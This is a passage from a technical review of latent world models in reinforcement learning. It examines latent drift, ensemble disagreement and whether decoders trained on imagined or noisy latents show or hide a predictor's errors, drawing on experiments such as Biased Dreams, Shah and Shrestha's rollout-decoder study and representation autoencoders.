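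Berger and colleagues plotted some of these rollouts in two dimensions, over arrows showing how latents usually move. Rollouts from unusual starts bent back towards the main paths of familiar latents. A comparison model that predicts joint positions and speeds directly, without images, became unstable from unusual starts. They call the pull towards familiar latents an attractor, but describe the plots as qualitative and the findings as observations rather than definitive results. The continuous models' latents have 230 numbers each, so a rollout could be far from the encoded latents in directions that a two-dimensional plot doesn't show.

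The measurements of error are stronger evidence. A state decoder, trained jointly with the world model, read the body's position from each latent. Berger and colleagues then carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared the resulting positions with the decoded ones. The error grew over the 50 steps from both kinds of start, but disagreement did not. Disagreement stayed low from familiar starts, and from unusual starts it began high and quickly fell to the same low level.

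Part of that fall may come from selecting the starts by their disagreement. If we pick the latents with the highest disagreement, the ones that follow will tend to have less, just as the tallest people tend to have shorter children. The familiar starts are better evidence that disagreement misses accumulated error, because selection can't explain their result. They had the lowest disagreement to begin with, so selection alone would make it rise, yet it stayed low while the position error grew.

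Over 5,000 imagined rollouts per setting, the predicted reward was also systematically higher than the simulator's for the same actions. When the model received a new observation before every prediction, its reward estimates were accurate. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar regions are also the rewarding ones, since a trained agent mostly sees its own successes. The policy may also contribute to the overestimate, because it had learned to choose actions with high predicted rewards and so would favour any that the model overrated.

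### Does disagreement mark the limit of reliable imagination?

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, built a method on the assumption that it does. They added a five-member ensemble to DreamerV3 and discarded imagined rollouts in which the members disagreed far more than usual for that depth on at least a quarter of the latents. They also used the disagreement as an exploration bonus. After 100,000 training steps on a simulated motorway, the agent earned 476 points, against 375 for plain DreamerV3. Filtering without the bonus also beat plain DreamerV3, so the discarded rollouts were probably worse than average.

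In this study, disagreement rose with depth on all four benchmarks, which looks like the opposite of what Berger and colleagues found. The exploration bonus may explain much of the difference, because it rewarded the policy for seeking out disagreement, and the same policy chose the actions in the imagined rollouts. The two ensembles also had different targets. Liu and colleagues trained theirs to predict the encoder's features for the next image, while the one in *Biased Dreams* predicted the next value of the model's memory.

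Liu and colleagues did not report whether disagreement tracks a rollout's true error. They give one example in which the predicted and true rewards differ by about 0.1 in the first predicted frame and 1.3 in the seventh. Their filter may well remove rollouts that enter unfamiliar regions, but a rollout that returned to familiar latents representing the wrong state would have low disagreement and pass.

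### An obstacle that fades from the latent

Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, tracked a single fact, the presence of an obstacle, through a rollout. They trained one recurrent state-space model, with one random seed, to drive in the CARLA simulator, and alongside it a probe to detect obstacles from an encoded latent. They tested the probe on 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that the probe scores a random obstacle scene higher than a random clear one, so 0.5 is chance.

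| Latent | AUC | Gap between average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 0.85 | 4.89 |
| After 1 imagined step | 0.79 | 3.59 |
| After 5 | 0.77 | 3.01 |
| After 10 | 0.74 | 2.54 |
| After 15 | 0.71 | 2.11 |

The planner avoided all 28 obstacles when it had their exact positions from the simulator, and none when it didn't. Ensemble disagreement could not distinguish obstacle scenes from clear ones either (AUC 0.52 after one step). This test is somewhat indirect, because an ensemble might respond to lost information without responding to obstacles themselves.

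Kwon and colleagues argue that the decline shows the predictor is the bottleneck, because the probe is the same throughout. This doesn't follow. The probe was trained on encoded latents, so it may be failing on imagined ones because they are unfamiliar, as a decoder might. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this problem and offer two replies. First, a constant difference between encoded and imagined latents would lower the scores only once, at the start, but the scores kept falling. Second, the largest drop came at the first step, which fits a predictor that loses information immediately and keeps losing it.

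Neither reply settles the matter. The difference between encoded and imagined latents may grow with depth, as drift usually does, and a probe that fails on unfamiliar latents would then produce the same steady decline. The gap between average scores shrank by 2.78 in total, and nearly half of that (1.30) came at the first step. This large drop fits the rival explanation at least as well, because the input changes from encoded to imagined latents at that step.

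Another difficulty is that the labels describe the frame from which each rollout started, and Kwon and colleagues had no labels for the later, imagined moments. If the planned actions take the car past an obstacle, even a perfect predictor would remove the obstacle from the latent. Encoding the real frames that followed the same actions would show how much of the fading was correct.

### What a retrained readout would show

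Kwon and colleagues propose retraining the probe on imagined latents as the next test. For a fair comparison, its labels should come from carrying out the same actions in the simulator. If the new probe scored 0.85 after 15 steps, matching the score on encoded latents, then the imagined latents still contained the obstacle and the old probe had missed it. If the score stayed at 0.71, the predictor would be the more likely cause, though a larger probe might still recover more. An intermediate score would suggest that both the old probe and the predictor contributed.

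The objection applies to any readout trained on encoded latents, including the state decoder in *Biased Dreams*. Its position error could grow because the latents are wrong or because the decoder decodes them incorrectly. Berger and colleagues found that the decoded images and body positions largely agreed, but this is weak evidence that the decoding is correct, since both decoders were trained on the same encoded latents. The ensemble's low disagreement is stronger evidence because it suggests that the late latents resemble the training latents. If they do, the state decoder should decode them correctly, and the error must be in the latents. But this argument depends on the ensemble's disagreement rising for unfamiliar latents, and the ensemble was also trained only on encoded ones. Retraining the state decoder on imagined latents would be a more direct test.

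Some studies have addressed part of the problem. Yalovetzky and colleagues fitted their main probe to latents predicted one step ahead, but applied it up to 70 steps ahead. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also decoded physical states from imagined latents, using frozen probes, and warned that the results at longer horizons may include probe errors. Their drift scores and the accuracy of the decoded states ranked the models in mostly the same order (rank correlation 0.81), but for most image-based models the decoded states were more accurate than expected from the drift scores.

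Retraining a readout on imagined latents can also hide errors that affect planning. Suppose every rollout underestimates a push, so that the block always ends up 2 centimetres short of its true position. A readout trained on these latents with the true positions as targets will learn to add the missing 2 centimetres. The planner makes no such correction, so it will act as if the block had stopped short. A retrained readout is therefore a good test of whether information survives in a latent, but it doesn't reliably show how the rest of the model uses that information.

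### Smooth motion that ignores friction

In *Biased Dreams*, the readout gave the position of a body. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, used readouts of height and vertical speed to examine how a body moves. They worked with a DreamerV3 model of a simulated walker that receives physical measurements instead of images. Its decoder returns measurements too, so the researchers could take the height z and the vertical speed v from the decoded rollout. They then measured how far each step departs from motion at constant speed:

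error = average over t of [zₜ₊₁ − (zₜ + 0.025·vₜ)]² + [vₜ₊₁ − vₜ]²

Each step lasts 0.025 seconds. Real walking has some error by this measure because feet hit the ground and speeds change. The imagined rollouts had about 180 times the error of simulated ones over 16 steps, and about 30 times over 64 steps.

These ratios are hard to interpret because only the imagined motion passed through the decoder. If decoding adds small errors to height and speed, independently at each step, the measured error rises even when the latents are right. Much of the excess error came from a burst lasting one or two steps, which Schäfer and colleagues call an encoder-decoder transient. Decoding the encoded latents of real observations would show how much of the excess the decoder adds.

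The response to friction is more informative. Schäfer and colleagues varied the floor's friction from 0.1 to 1.7 times its normal value. At a fifth of normal friction, the walker's reward fell below half its normal value. The error of the real motion changed with friction, but the error of the imagined motion stayed statistically flat in all three training runs. After an initial burst, the imagined walker moved smoothly, without the sharp footfalls of the real one. A model trained only on a normal floor could hardly have learned about slippery ones, so the researchers trained another on the full range of friction. The error of its imagined motion was flat too.

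The study concludes that the model continues motion without representing the forces behind it. A simpler explanation is that the model may have seen too little to detect the friction, since each rollout began with only five observations, covering an eighth of a second and less than one stride. In either case, the decoded motion would look much the same on ice as on a normal floor, so a viewer could not tell the difference from how smooth it looked. The study did not measure whether the latents were familiar.

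### Why a wrong return looks cleaner

The clearest departure from the encoded latents is in *VPFlow*, where training never required the predictor to stay near them. Predictors that contract may also leave the encoded set if it is hollow, like the pendulum's circle. Falling disagreement and growing error suggest that recurrent state-space models are the most likely to return to familiar latents for the wrong state. LeWorldModel's preserved spread and DINO-WM's misplaced maze agent suggest that joint-embedding models can also produce ordinary latents for wrong states, but nobody has shown that their rollouts leave the encoded set and then return.

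The two-pixel example shows how a latent can return to the line of encoded latents with the wrong state. In each step, the predictor adds b·z₂ to z₁ and multiplies z₂ by c, and training fixes neither b nor c. Suppose b = 0.5, c = 0.8, and the predictor starts from the unusual latent (−0.5, 0.4) in a scene at rest, so z₁ should stay at −0.5. After n steps, the distance from the line is 0.4·0.8ⁿ, and the error in the state is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. The decoder with stray weights w = (0.1, 0.4) adds a flaw of 0.4·z₂ to the right-hand pixel.

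| Step | Distance from the line | Error in the state | Flaw in the right pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.002 |

The rollout returns to the line, but at about 0.5 instead of −0.5. An ensemble of such predictors, each with its own random b and c, would disagree in proportion to z₂. As z₂ shrank, their disagreement would fall while the error in the state grew, as in *Biased Dreams*. The flaw in the picture also shrinks, because the decoder receives latents increasingly like those it trained on.

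Berger and colleagues do not know what causes the attractor in real models, though they suspect it comes from how such models learn their latents. They also did not compare the sharpness of the decoded pictures with disagreement. If real decoders behave like this one, a viewer who looks for visual flaws will trust the later frames, where the state is wrong, over the early ones, where it is nearly right.

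## Controlled experiments that train the decoder on imagined latents

If a decoder decodes imagined latents badly because it was never trained on them, researchers can train it to decode imagined rollouts, with the real frames as targets. This is observation overshooting, which PlaNet's designers set aside as too computationally demanding. Engineers have used a version of it when compressing physical simulations into small latent systems. The method in *Rollout-LaSDI* (2025) encodes a simulated state, solves the latent dynamics over a random stretch of time, decodes the result and compares it with the simulation. Shah and Shrestha measured the effect of this training in a world model after finding no earlier measurement.

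### One extra term in the loss

Their test system is the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes irregular waves such as the wrinkles in a flame front. The system is chaotic, and a computer can calculate its true future to compare with any forecast. Each observation is a row of 64 numbers, which the encoder reduces to a latent of 32 numbers. Each predicted step covers 0.1 time units, and there are no actions.

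The training loss adds up the following squared differences.

| Term | Model's output | Target |
|---|---|---|
| One-step prediction | pred(zₜ) | zₜ₊₁ |
| Rollout prediction | ẑₜ₊ₖ | zₜ₊ₖ |
| Decoded one-step prediction | dec(pred(zₜ)) | oₜ₊₁ |
| Reconstruction | dec(enc(oₜ)) | oₜ |
| Rollout-decoded reconstruction (new) | dec(ẑₜ₊ₖ) | oₜ₊ₖ |

Here k runs from 1 to 128, and a weight λ, normally 0.3, multiplies the new term. The encoded latents in the first three rows come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Setting λ to zero gives the baseline. Only λ differs between the two versions, which have the same data, random seeds and number of parameters (193,568). The baseline already trains its predictor on free-running rollouts of 128 steps, so the new term adds only a penalty on the decoded rollouts. It required 40 percent more decoder evaluations and made training 5 to 10 percent slower.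 PlaNet's objection about the extra computation is weaker here because each decoded "picture" is only 64 numbers long.

Shah and Shrestha scored each model by its valid prediction time. The model receives one true state and then runs freely until the error of its decoded forecast reaches half the wave's normal variation. A forecast that always gave the long-run average would have twice that error. The baseline's forecasts lasted 3.87 time units, or about 39 steps. With the new term they lasted 6.97 time units, 1.8 times as long. Both figures are averages over three random seeds that were not used to choose the settings. A forecast that the wave will not change lasts 2.4 time units.

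The new term did better in all ten configurations that the researchers had fixed in advance, by factors of 1.71 to 2.50. One of the ten repeats the best configuration with new seeds, and all ten use the same equation, so they are variations on one experiment, not independent replications. The direction of the effect is still hard to doubt, because the new term also did better in all 30 comparisons between individual seeds.

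The effect also depended on the width of the latent. In a shorter training run of 160 epochs (passes over the data), the valid prediction times were:

| Numbers in the latent | Baseline | With the new term | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.00 | 4.20 | 1.41 |
| 24 | 2.77 | 4.73 | 1.71 |
| 32 | 2.60 | 5.90 | 2.30 |
| 48 | 2.27 | 5.67 | 2.50 |

This fits the argument that wider latents leave more directions untrained. But the predictor widened with the latent, so the sweep doesn't isolate the decoder's effect. With 48-number latents, the baseline did worse than the forecast of no change, which inflates the last ratio. Shah and Shrestha ran this analysis after the main experiment and call it descriptive.

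### How far the result reaches

The equation is small enough to predict without a latent. A network that predicts the 64 numbers directly, and trains on its own outputs, reached 7.00 time units. On this system, the new term therefore made a latent model perform as well as a model without a decoder. The experiment doesn't cover camera images, for which a latent is really needed.

The models limit these forecasts more than chaos does. Small errors in this system grow on average by a factor of about 2.7 every 23 time units, so over 7 time units chaos should enlarge an error by only about a third. Another kind of network, which had no latent bottleneck and started from 50 true states, reached 73 time units on the same equation. Even the improved model is a weak forecaster, and the benefit might be smaller in a strong one.

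Preliminary tests on two control tasks showed little benefit from the new term once training was equal. On a pendulum swing-up task, Shah and Shrestha cut the training data to a quarter but kept the same number of passes over it, which also cut the training updates to a quarter. The agent with the new term then scored −191 and the baseline −1,263 (higher is better). With the updates restored, the agent with the new term scored −165 and the baseline −177. On a task with a pole on a cart, the baseline did slightly better at two of the three data sizes.

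The new term did help when the planner ran the model differently from how it ran in training. When the planner reset the predictor's memory at each step, the baseline lost 9.0 points on the pendulum and the agent with the new term lost 1.8. When the planner kept the memory, as in training, the two scored almost the same.

### Which part of the model improved?

The new term trains the decoder, but its gradient also passes back through the rollout to the predictor and the encoder. Longer forecasts could therefore come from a decoder that decodes drifted latents better, from latents that drift less, or from both.

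Shah and Shrestha compared the two versions at equal drift. They divided drift by the average distance between the encoded latents of unrelated states, so a value of 1 means the imagined latent is as far from the true one as an unrelated state's latent would be on average. At a drift of 0.3, the decoded forecast had an error of 0.38 without the new term and 0.28 with it. At 0.4, the errors were 0.52 and 0.47. The errors at equal drift differed between the versions in all three seeds, so the new term seems to make the decoder more accurate on drifted latents. If it had only reduced drift, these errors should have been the same. Drift was also somewhat lower with the new term (0.33 against 0.39 after 3.9 time units), so the predictor probably improved too.

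A decoder can also lower its squared error by fading an uncertain forecast towards the average, but that would explain very little here. If the forecast varies as much as the truth, the best uniform fading only lowers the error from 0.38 to 0.37.

This comparison has a weakness because the new term also trains the encoder. The two versions therefore have different latent spaces, and the same amount of drift can affect the decoded output differently in each. For example, if a decoder returns z₁ + 0.1·z₂, a drift of 0.3 along z₁ changes its output by 0.3, but the same drift along z₂ changes it by only 0.03. If training moves the predictor's errors from z₁ to z₂, the decoded error at equal drift falls to a tenth, even though the decoder hasn't changed. The new term encourages this shift because it penalises only errors that show in the decoded output. The pictures would then look cleaner while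 the latents were as far from the truth as before.

Another arm of the experiment suggests that much of the gain did come through the encoder and predictor. In this arm the model had two decoders of the same shape, one trained on rollouts and the other trained only on encoded latents and one-step predictions, as in the baseline. Shah and Shrestha added this arm to test whether a single decoder could do both jobs, and found that it mostly could. When the two-decoder model's forecasts passed gradually from one decoder to the other, it did worse than the shared decoder in seven of ten configurations despite having 25.7 percent more parameters, so extra capacity can't explain the main result.

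They also scored this arm using only the decoder that had never trained on rollouts. With the new seeds, the arm's forecasts lasted 6.13 time units, 2.26 more than the baseline's. With the shared decoder, the gain was 3.10. In nine of the ten configurations, at least two-thirds of the shared decoder's gain remained. Apparently, an ordinary decoder could decode these rollouts well because the latents had changed. The fractions are only a rough estimate of how much of the gain came from the latents, since this decoder also trained alongside the altered encoder and may have learned something different from the baseline's.

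Researchers could settle the question by blocking the new term's gradient at the latent, so that only the decoder learns from it. Shah and Shrestha leave such tests to later work.

A larger robotics study has the same difficulty. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder on every latent of a rollout, together with the encoder and predictor. They measured picture quality by PSNR, which expresses squared pixel error in decibels (a gain of 10 dB means a tenth of the error). After 100 simulator steps, the decoded pictures scored 25.22 dB, compared with 15.53 dB for a model trained on one-step predictions. But the two models also differed in how the predictor was trained. An intermediate version, trained on rollouts but penalised only for the last latent prediction in each window, scored 23.84 dB.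 It used the same picture loss as the full method, so the last 1.4 dB came from better training of the latent predictions. The other 8.3 dB could have come from any part of the model.

### Training the decoder alone

Many image generators, like world models, produce a latent and then use a separately trained decoder to draw it. The decoder is trained on encoded latents but has to draw generated ones. In *Image Tokenizer Needs Post-Training*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) froze everything except the decoder and trained it further on generated latents. FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, fell from 1.60 to 1.36 for their own system and also fell for each of three other systems. The generator didn't change, so the whole improvement came from the decoder.

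A generated latent has no true image to serve as the decoder's target, so Qiu and colleagues kept most of a real image's latent and let the generator fill in the rest. With a generator called LlamaGen, keeping 95 percent of the latent improved the FID from 3.80 to 3.51, but keeping 70 percent worsened it to 4.60. This is probably because a latent with more generated content corresponds less closely to the target image, so the decoder learns to draw things that the latent doesn't represent.

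*Adaptive 1D Video Diffusion Autoencoder* (2026) describes a similar gain for video. After 40,000 further training steps on latents that contained the generator's errors, the decoder no longer produced patch-like artefacts. The video looked better, but the generator still made the same errors. A person inspecting a world model would lose the artefacts as a visible sign of such errors.

### A decoder that corrects the predictor

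Rollout training can teach a decoder to correct the world model's errors as well as remove artefacts, because the target is the true future rather than the future that the latent represents. The decoded picture would then hide those errors, as in the earlier example of a readout that adds a missing 2 centimetres. Whether a decoder can learn such a correction depends on whether it can distinguish imagined latents from encoded ones.

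Suppose the predictor always places the block two pixels too far right. Suppose also that the latent is (p, s), where p is the block's position in pixels and s is 0 in every encoded latent. When the block really ends at 98, the imagined latent has p = 100.

If s is 0 in imagined latents too, this one is identical to the encoded latent of a block at 100. The decoder then has one input with two targets: 100 from encoded frames and 98 from rollouts. With a weight of λ on the rollouts, the position that minimises the squared error is

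100 − 2λ/(1 + λ)

For λ = 0.5 this is 99.33. The decoder corrects a third of the error, but it now draws the block in real frames two-thirds of a pixel too far left. A re-encoding control, which encodes a real frame and then decodes it, would reveal this shift. A decoder that outputs pixels would be more likely to blend the two pictures, giving the block soft edges. Shah and Shrestha saw a conflict of this general kind when they paired a linear decoder with a latent of 128 numbers. Forecasts lasted 0.43 time units with one decoder for both jobs and 0.90 with two.

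Suppose that imagined latents are slightly off-distribution, with s = 1. A decoder that computes the position as p + w·s can learn w = −2. It then draws every encoded frame correctly and moves every imagined block back to its true place. Both losses are zero, and the re-encoding control is perfect. Ordinary training left w at its initial value in the earlier linear example, but training on rollouts here sets w to the value that cancels the predictor's error.

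The planner still uses the uncorrected latent. Suppose the goal is a block at 100, with latent (100, 0), and we compare two plans. The ordinary decoder in this table has w = 0.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Where the block really ends | 98 | 100 |
| Imagined latent | (100, 1) | (102, 1) |
| Squared distance from the goal latent | 1 | 5 |
| Position drawn by the ordinary decoder | 100 | 102 |
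| Position drawn by the decoder trained on rollouts | 98 | 100 |

The planner chooses plan A, which falls short of the goal. In the ordinary renders, plan A appears to reach the goal, so a viewer would understand the choice. The corrected renders show both plans accurately, so a viewer would see the planner reject the plan that succeeds. They would naturally conclude that the planner is broken, when the fault is in the predictor.

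A decoder can correct only the part of an error that it can infer from the latent. If the predictor misses by two pixels to the left as often as to the right, and the latent doesn't show which, the decoder can't undo the error and will tend to smear the block across both positions. Real predictors presumably make some errors that the decoder can infer and some that it can't. Shah and Shrestha did not measure how much of their gain came from correcting errors.

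A decoder that removes a known bias is useful for forecasting, because a forecaster wants the decoded forecast to match the future and nobody acts on the latent behind it. The same is true when another program acts on the pictures. In one test, Tang and colleagues decoded imagined latents and gave the pictures to a robot policy that needs camera images. Correction would help there because the policy never receives the latent. But correction does harm when people use the pictures to find out what the model predicts, why a planner preferred one plan, or which component failed.

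It also matters which parts of the model the decoder's loss trains. In Shah and Shrestha's method, the predictor receives the gradient too, so it may learn to stop misplacing the block, which would leave the decoder nothing to correct. With a frozen predictor, only the decoder can reduce the loss. *Qantara* (2026), which extends LeWorldModel, trains its display decoder this way. The decoder learns to reproduce real pixels from predicted latents, and no gradient returns to the encoder or predictor. The decoder therefore can't alter the model, but it can still correct the model's errors in the pictures. In the published rollouts, the angle of the Push-T block still drifts after a few steps, so any correction was incomplete.

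### Does a good picture clear the predictor?

A decoder probe for LeWorldModel shows how this affects a diagnosis. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added a high-level planner to a frozen LeWorldModel. The new planner uses a second predictor, which jumps several steps at a time, to choose latents as intermediate goals, and the ordinary planner then tries to reach them. On Push-T, with goals 50 steps away, adding the high-level planner lowered success from 52.7 to 38.7 percent.

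To check whether the latents were at fault, Caselli and colleagues trained a decoder with the whole world model frozen. They trained it first on encoded latents, then on encoded and predicted latents together, with half weight on the predicted ones. On validation data, pictures from encoded latents scored 36.89 dB. Pictures from predicted latents scored 33.08 dB, which means their squared error was about 2.4 times as large. Caselli and colleagues call the predicted latents "highly decodable" and infer that the control failures are more likely to come from planning, timing or the choice of intermediate goals than from a completely uninformative latent.

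The predicted latent must contain information about the scene, or no decoder could draw it so well. But the latent could still be inaccurate, which would make planning fail even if the planner itself worked correctly. The predictor may put the block in slightly the wrong place every time, and this decoder could have learned to correct that error because it was trained to draw the true scene from predicted latents. Its score therefore shows that a trained network can recover the scene from the predicted latent. The planner has no such network and only measures distances between latents.

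PSNR also averages over the whole picture, which is mostly background in Push-T. An otherwise perfect frame of 224 by 224 pixels would still score 32.5 dB if it were missing a dot 12 pixels wide that differed from the background by half the brightness range. The probe's predicted latents also came from recorded actions, one jump past an encoded frame, whereas the failures occurred with actions the planner had found by search.

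Caselli and colleagues have better evidence for their conclusion elsewhere in the paper. When they replaced the intermediate goals with encoded latents of real future frames, success rose to 73.3 percent, so the ordinary planner can follow good goals. The test replaces both the search and the high-level predictor, so it doesn't show which one produces the bad goals. When they restricted the search to the neighbourhood of recorded actions and kept the same predictor, success rose from 38.7 to 48.7 percent. The search clearly contributes to the problem, though perhaps only because it finds actions on which the predictor is wrong.

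*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) separates the two more cleanly for LeWorldModel without the extra level. It compares how well the planner's cost ranks candidate plans on Push-T when computed from predicted latents and from encoded latents of the real outcomes. The rank correlation with the true physical error was 0.188 for predicted latents and 0.631 for encoded ones. By then, the predictor's error had fallen by 82 percent since the first epoch of training. Much of the difficulty in ranking these plans therefore comes from the predicted latents. The comparison used the ordinary predictor, not the one that Caselli and colleagues added, but it shows that a predictor can mislead a planner even after its error has fallen a long way.

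### Familiar scenes, unfamiliar latents

Some researchers try to make a decoder suit the rollouts by choosing its training scenes carefully. In *Valdi*, Lindenberg and Chitta (2026) built a world model for a simple driving game in which the road ahead is partly hidden. Its predictor is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a latent and can return different futures from the same start. To see how varied these futures were, they generated 100 from each starting point, decoded the last latent of each, and measured how much the pictures differed.

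They trained a separate decoder for each finished model, on frames collected while that model drove. They argue that each decoder has learned the latents its own model produces, so the pictures "faithfully reflect that model's predictions". This solves a real problem, because a clumsy driver's frames might show mostly grass, and a decoder trained on them would have few examples of the road that a good driver stays on.

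But every latent in that training set still comes from the encoder, not the predictor. Collecting frames with the model's own policy only changes which scenes the decoder learns from. If imagined latents differ from encoded ones in the same scenes, this decoder has had no training on the imagined ones.

Lindenberg and Chitta's measurements suggest that imagined latents differ from encoded ones. They applied the model's value estimate to each imagined latent and to the encoded latent that the car reached at the same moment. The imagined latents scored 1.53 higher after one step and 3.52 higher after five. The later figures are hard to interpret because the planner makes a new plan after every model step, so the car may not have carried out the actions in the original rollout. The one-step figure avoids that problem, but it doesn't show whether the imagined latents were off-distribution or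 were ordinary latents for a future better than the one that occurred.

The predictor was trained to remove noise in one step, but it produced more varied pictures when it used several. That may be real variety in the predicted roads. But if the extra steps also pushed latents outside the range the encoder produces, the decoder could have turned meaningless differences between latents into different-looking roads.

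Training the decoder on rollouts would not be a good remedy here, because a hidden road that may bend either way raises the same problem as the coin in Talvitie's example. The decoder would learn to draw the real bend from latents that validly represent the other one, or to blur the two. Either result would hide the variety that Lindenberg and Chitta wanted to display.

### Telling repair from correction

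A decoder trained on rollouts may draw a cleaner picture because it has learned to ignore a meaningless disturbance in the latent, and the picture can then still be faithful. But the decoder may also have changed where the block appears. To tell which happened, researchers can train a second decoder only on encoded latents and compare the two on the same rollouts.

*FactorJEPA* (2026), a model of street scenes, uses only a decoder of the second kind. Its training excludes all predicted latents, so that the decoder can't adapt to the habits of one prediction method. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, apply the same rule to a decoder that returns physical quantities such as the block's position. They train it on encoded latents, freeze it, and measure

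excess error = error on predicted latents − error on encoded latents

A perfect predictor has an excess error of zero, whatever the decoder does, because its latents are identical to the encoded ones. In the example with plans A and B, the frozen decoder would show the full two-pixel shift. Excess error is not very informative when the decoder is already poor on encoded latents. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, for example, the predictor accounted for only 0.3 percent of the total error.

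A frozen decoder may decode unfamiliar latents incorrectly. Cheung and He tested this by comparing the excess error with drift, which is measured without a decoder. Across fifteen training checkpoints on Push-T, average excess error and average drift rose and fell together (correlation 0.85), but for individual predictions there was almost no correlation (0.012). The frozen decoder is therefore reasonable for comparing versions of a model, but this test doesn't show that any single picture can be trusted.

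When the two decoders put the block in different places, either could be misrepresenting the latent. Researchers with a simulator can find out which one is wrong without using a decoder. They render the scene with the block at a series of known positions, encode each frame, and find which of these latents is closest to the imagined one by the planner's distance measure. For plan A, the closest is (100, 0), so the planner treats the block as being at 100, and the decoder that draws it at 98 has corrected the prediction.

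## Experiments with decoders trained on noisy latents

Training a decoder on rollouts requires running the predictor throughout training, and repeating the process whenever the predictor changes. Training on noisy latents takes less computation because it doesn't need a predictor. The training program adds random noise to each encoded latent and trains the decoder to reconstruct the original picture, in the hope that a decoder trained on slightly wrong latents will also work on generated ones.

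### What the noise teaches

With a frozen encoder, the basic loss is

‖dec(enc(oₜ) + σε) − oₜ‖²

where ε is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and σ sets the noise level. Each training latent becomes the centre of a cloud. For a LeWorldModel latent of 192 numbers, noise with σ = 0.1 moves the latent by about 0.1·√192, or 1.4. Only about 5 of the 192 directions lead to other still Push-T scenes, so some 97 percent of the squared length of the noise leads away from the encoded latents, into directions that ordinary training leaves out.

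The two-pixel decoder shows the benefit and the cost together. With noise on both coordinates, its expected loss is

⅓‖u − (1, −1)‖² + σ²‖u‖² + σ²‖w‖²

The minimum is at w = 0 and u = (1, −1)/(1 + 3σ²). As before, noise removes the stray response to the second coordinate, but here it also weakens the response to the first, which carries the state. Pictures decoded from clean latents lose 3 percent of their contrast at σ = 0.1 and 43 percent at σ = 0.5.

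If the decoder can be any function, the one with the lowest squared error returns a weighted average of the training pictures. The weight of picture i is proportional to exp(−‖z′ − zᵢ‖²/2σ²), where z′ is the noisy latent and zᵢ is the original latent of picture i. This is a soft version of the decoder that returns the nearest training picture. For the pinned block with σ = 0.2, the decoder averages over angles with a spread of about 11.5 degrees at the ordinary latent (1, 0). At (1.3, 0), which lies off the circle, the spread is about 10 degrees, so the off-distribution latent gets a slightly sharper picture. At the centre of the circle, all angles have equal weight and the picture is a smear.

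Many image decoders are also trained with an adversarial loss, which likewise discourages smears. A second network learns to spot unrealistic pictures, and the loss penalizes the decoder when that network flags its output.

### Better generated images, worse reconstructions

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, tested the method on an image generator. They trained a diffusion model to generate the latents of a frozen DINOv2 encoder, which DINO-WM also uses. For each training example, they drew σ as the absolute value of a normal variable with standard deviation τ. Because the encoder is frozen and the generator trains without the decoder, the comparison isolates the decoder's effect better than Shah and Shrestha's experiment with rollout training did.

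| τ | FID of reconstructions | FID of generated images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 4.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 4.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 4.28 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 4.20 |

Lower is better in both columns. These noise levels are high, because each patch of the latent has a variance of 1. The trade-off also appeared with other encoders. With MAE, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images, noise cut the FID of generated images from 16.14 to 8.38 but raised the FID of reconstructions from 0.16 to 0.28.

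Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder*, measured how well a decoder tolerates noise in its latents. They fine-tuned a trained decoder on noisy latents and compared its pictures with the originals as they added more noise. The scores are PSNR in decibels, and higher is better.

| Decoder | Clean latent | Noise of 0.1 | Noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
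| Original | 32.32 | 17.72 | 13.68 |
| Fine-tuned at a fixed level of 0.1 | 25.45 | 23.56 | 19.98 |
| Fine-tuned at random levels from 0 to 0.2 | 30.91 | 23.78 | 21.61 |

Adding noise of 0.1 to the latents multiplied the original decoder's squared error by about 29. Fine-tuning with random noise levels gave most of the protection and reduced quality on clean latents modestly, while fine-tuning with a fixed level reduced it by nearly 7 dB. Liu, Qin and colleagues think the decoder trained at a fixed level stopped using fine detail. The fine-tuning also introduced an adversarial loss, so noise may not account for every difference from the original decoder.

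They then also added noise to the finished latents just before decoding them. The generated images improved until the noise reached about 0.08, presumably because the decoder smoothed over detail that the generator had got wrong. Doing this with a world model would produce a picture of a latent that the model never predicted.

The benefit of training decoders on noisy latents may fade as generators improve. *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Tong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that it helped noticeably for about the first 15,000 steps of the generator's training but hardly at all by 120,000, so the team dropped it. They used weaker noise (τ = 0.2), and their benchmarks score how well an image matches its prompt, so small artefacts may not affect the results. An image generator also produces each latent afresh, whereas a world model's errors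 can build up over a rollout, so even a well-trained predictor may eventually produce latents as poor as those of a half-trained image generator.

### Noise on the predictor's inputs

World-model researchers also add noise to the past latents from which the predictor works. This is called context noise, and it does a different job:

decoder noise: dec(z + noise)

context noise: pred(past latents + noise, a)

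Decoder noise changes only the pictures. Context noise changes the rollout, whether or not anyone decodes it.

Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (*MIRA*, 2026) studied context noise in a world model of Rocket League, a video game in which cars hit a ball. They trained a predictor on past latents with a separate, random amount of noise on each frame, a method called diffusion forcing. After four seconds of free-running, its decoded frames had an FID of 10.7, against 32.5 for a predictor trained on clean past latents. Over five minutes, the clean-trained predictor's FID settled at about ten times that of the noise-trained one. Diffusion forcing also trains on every frame of a clip at once instead of only the next one, so noise may not explain the whole gap.

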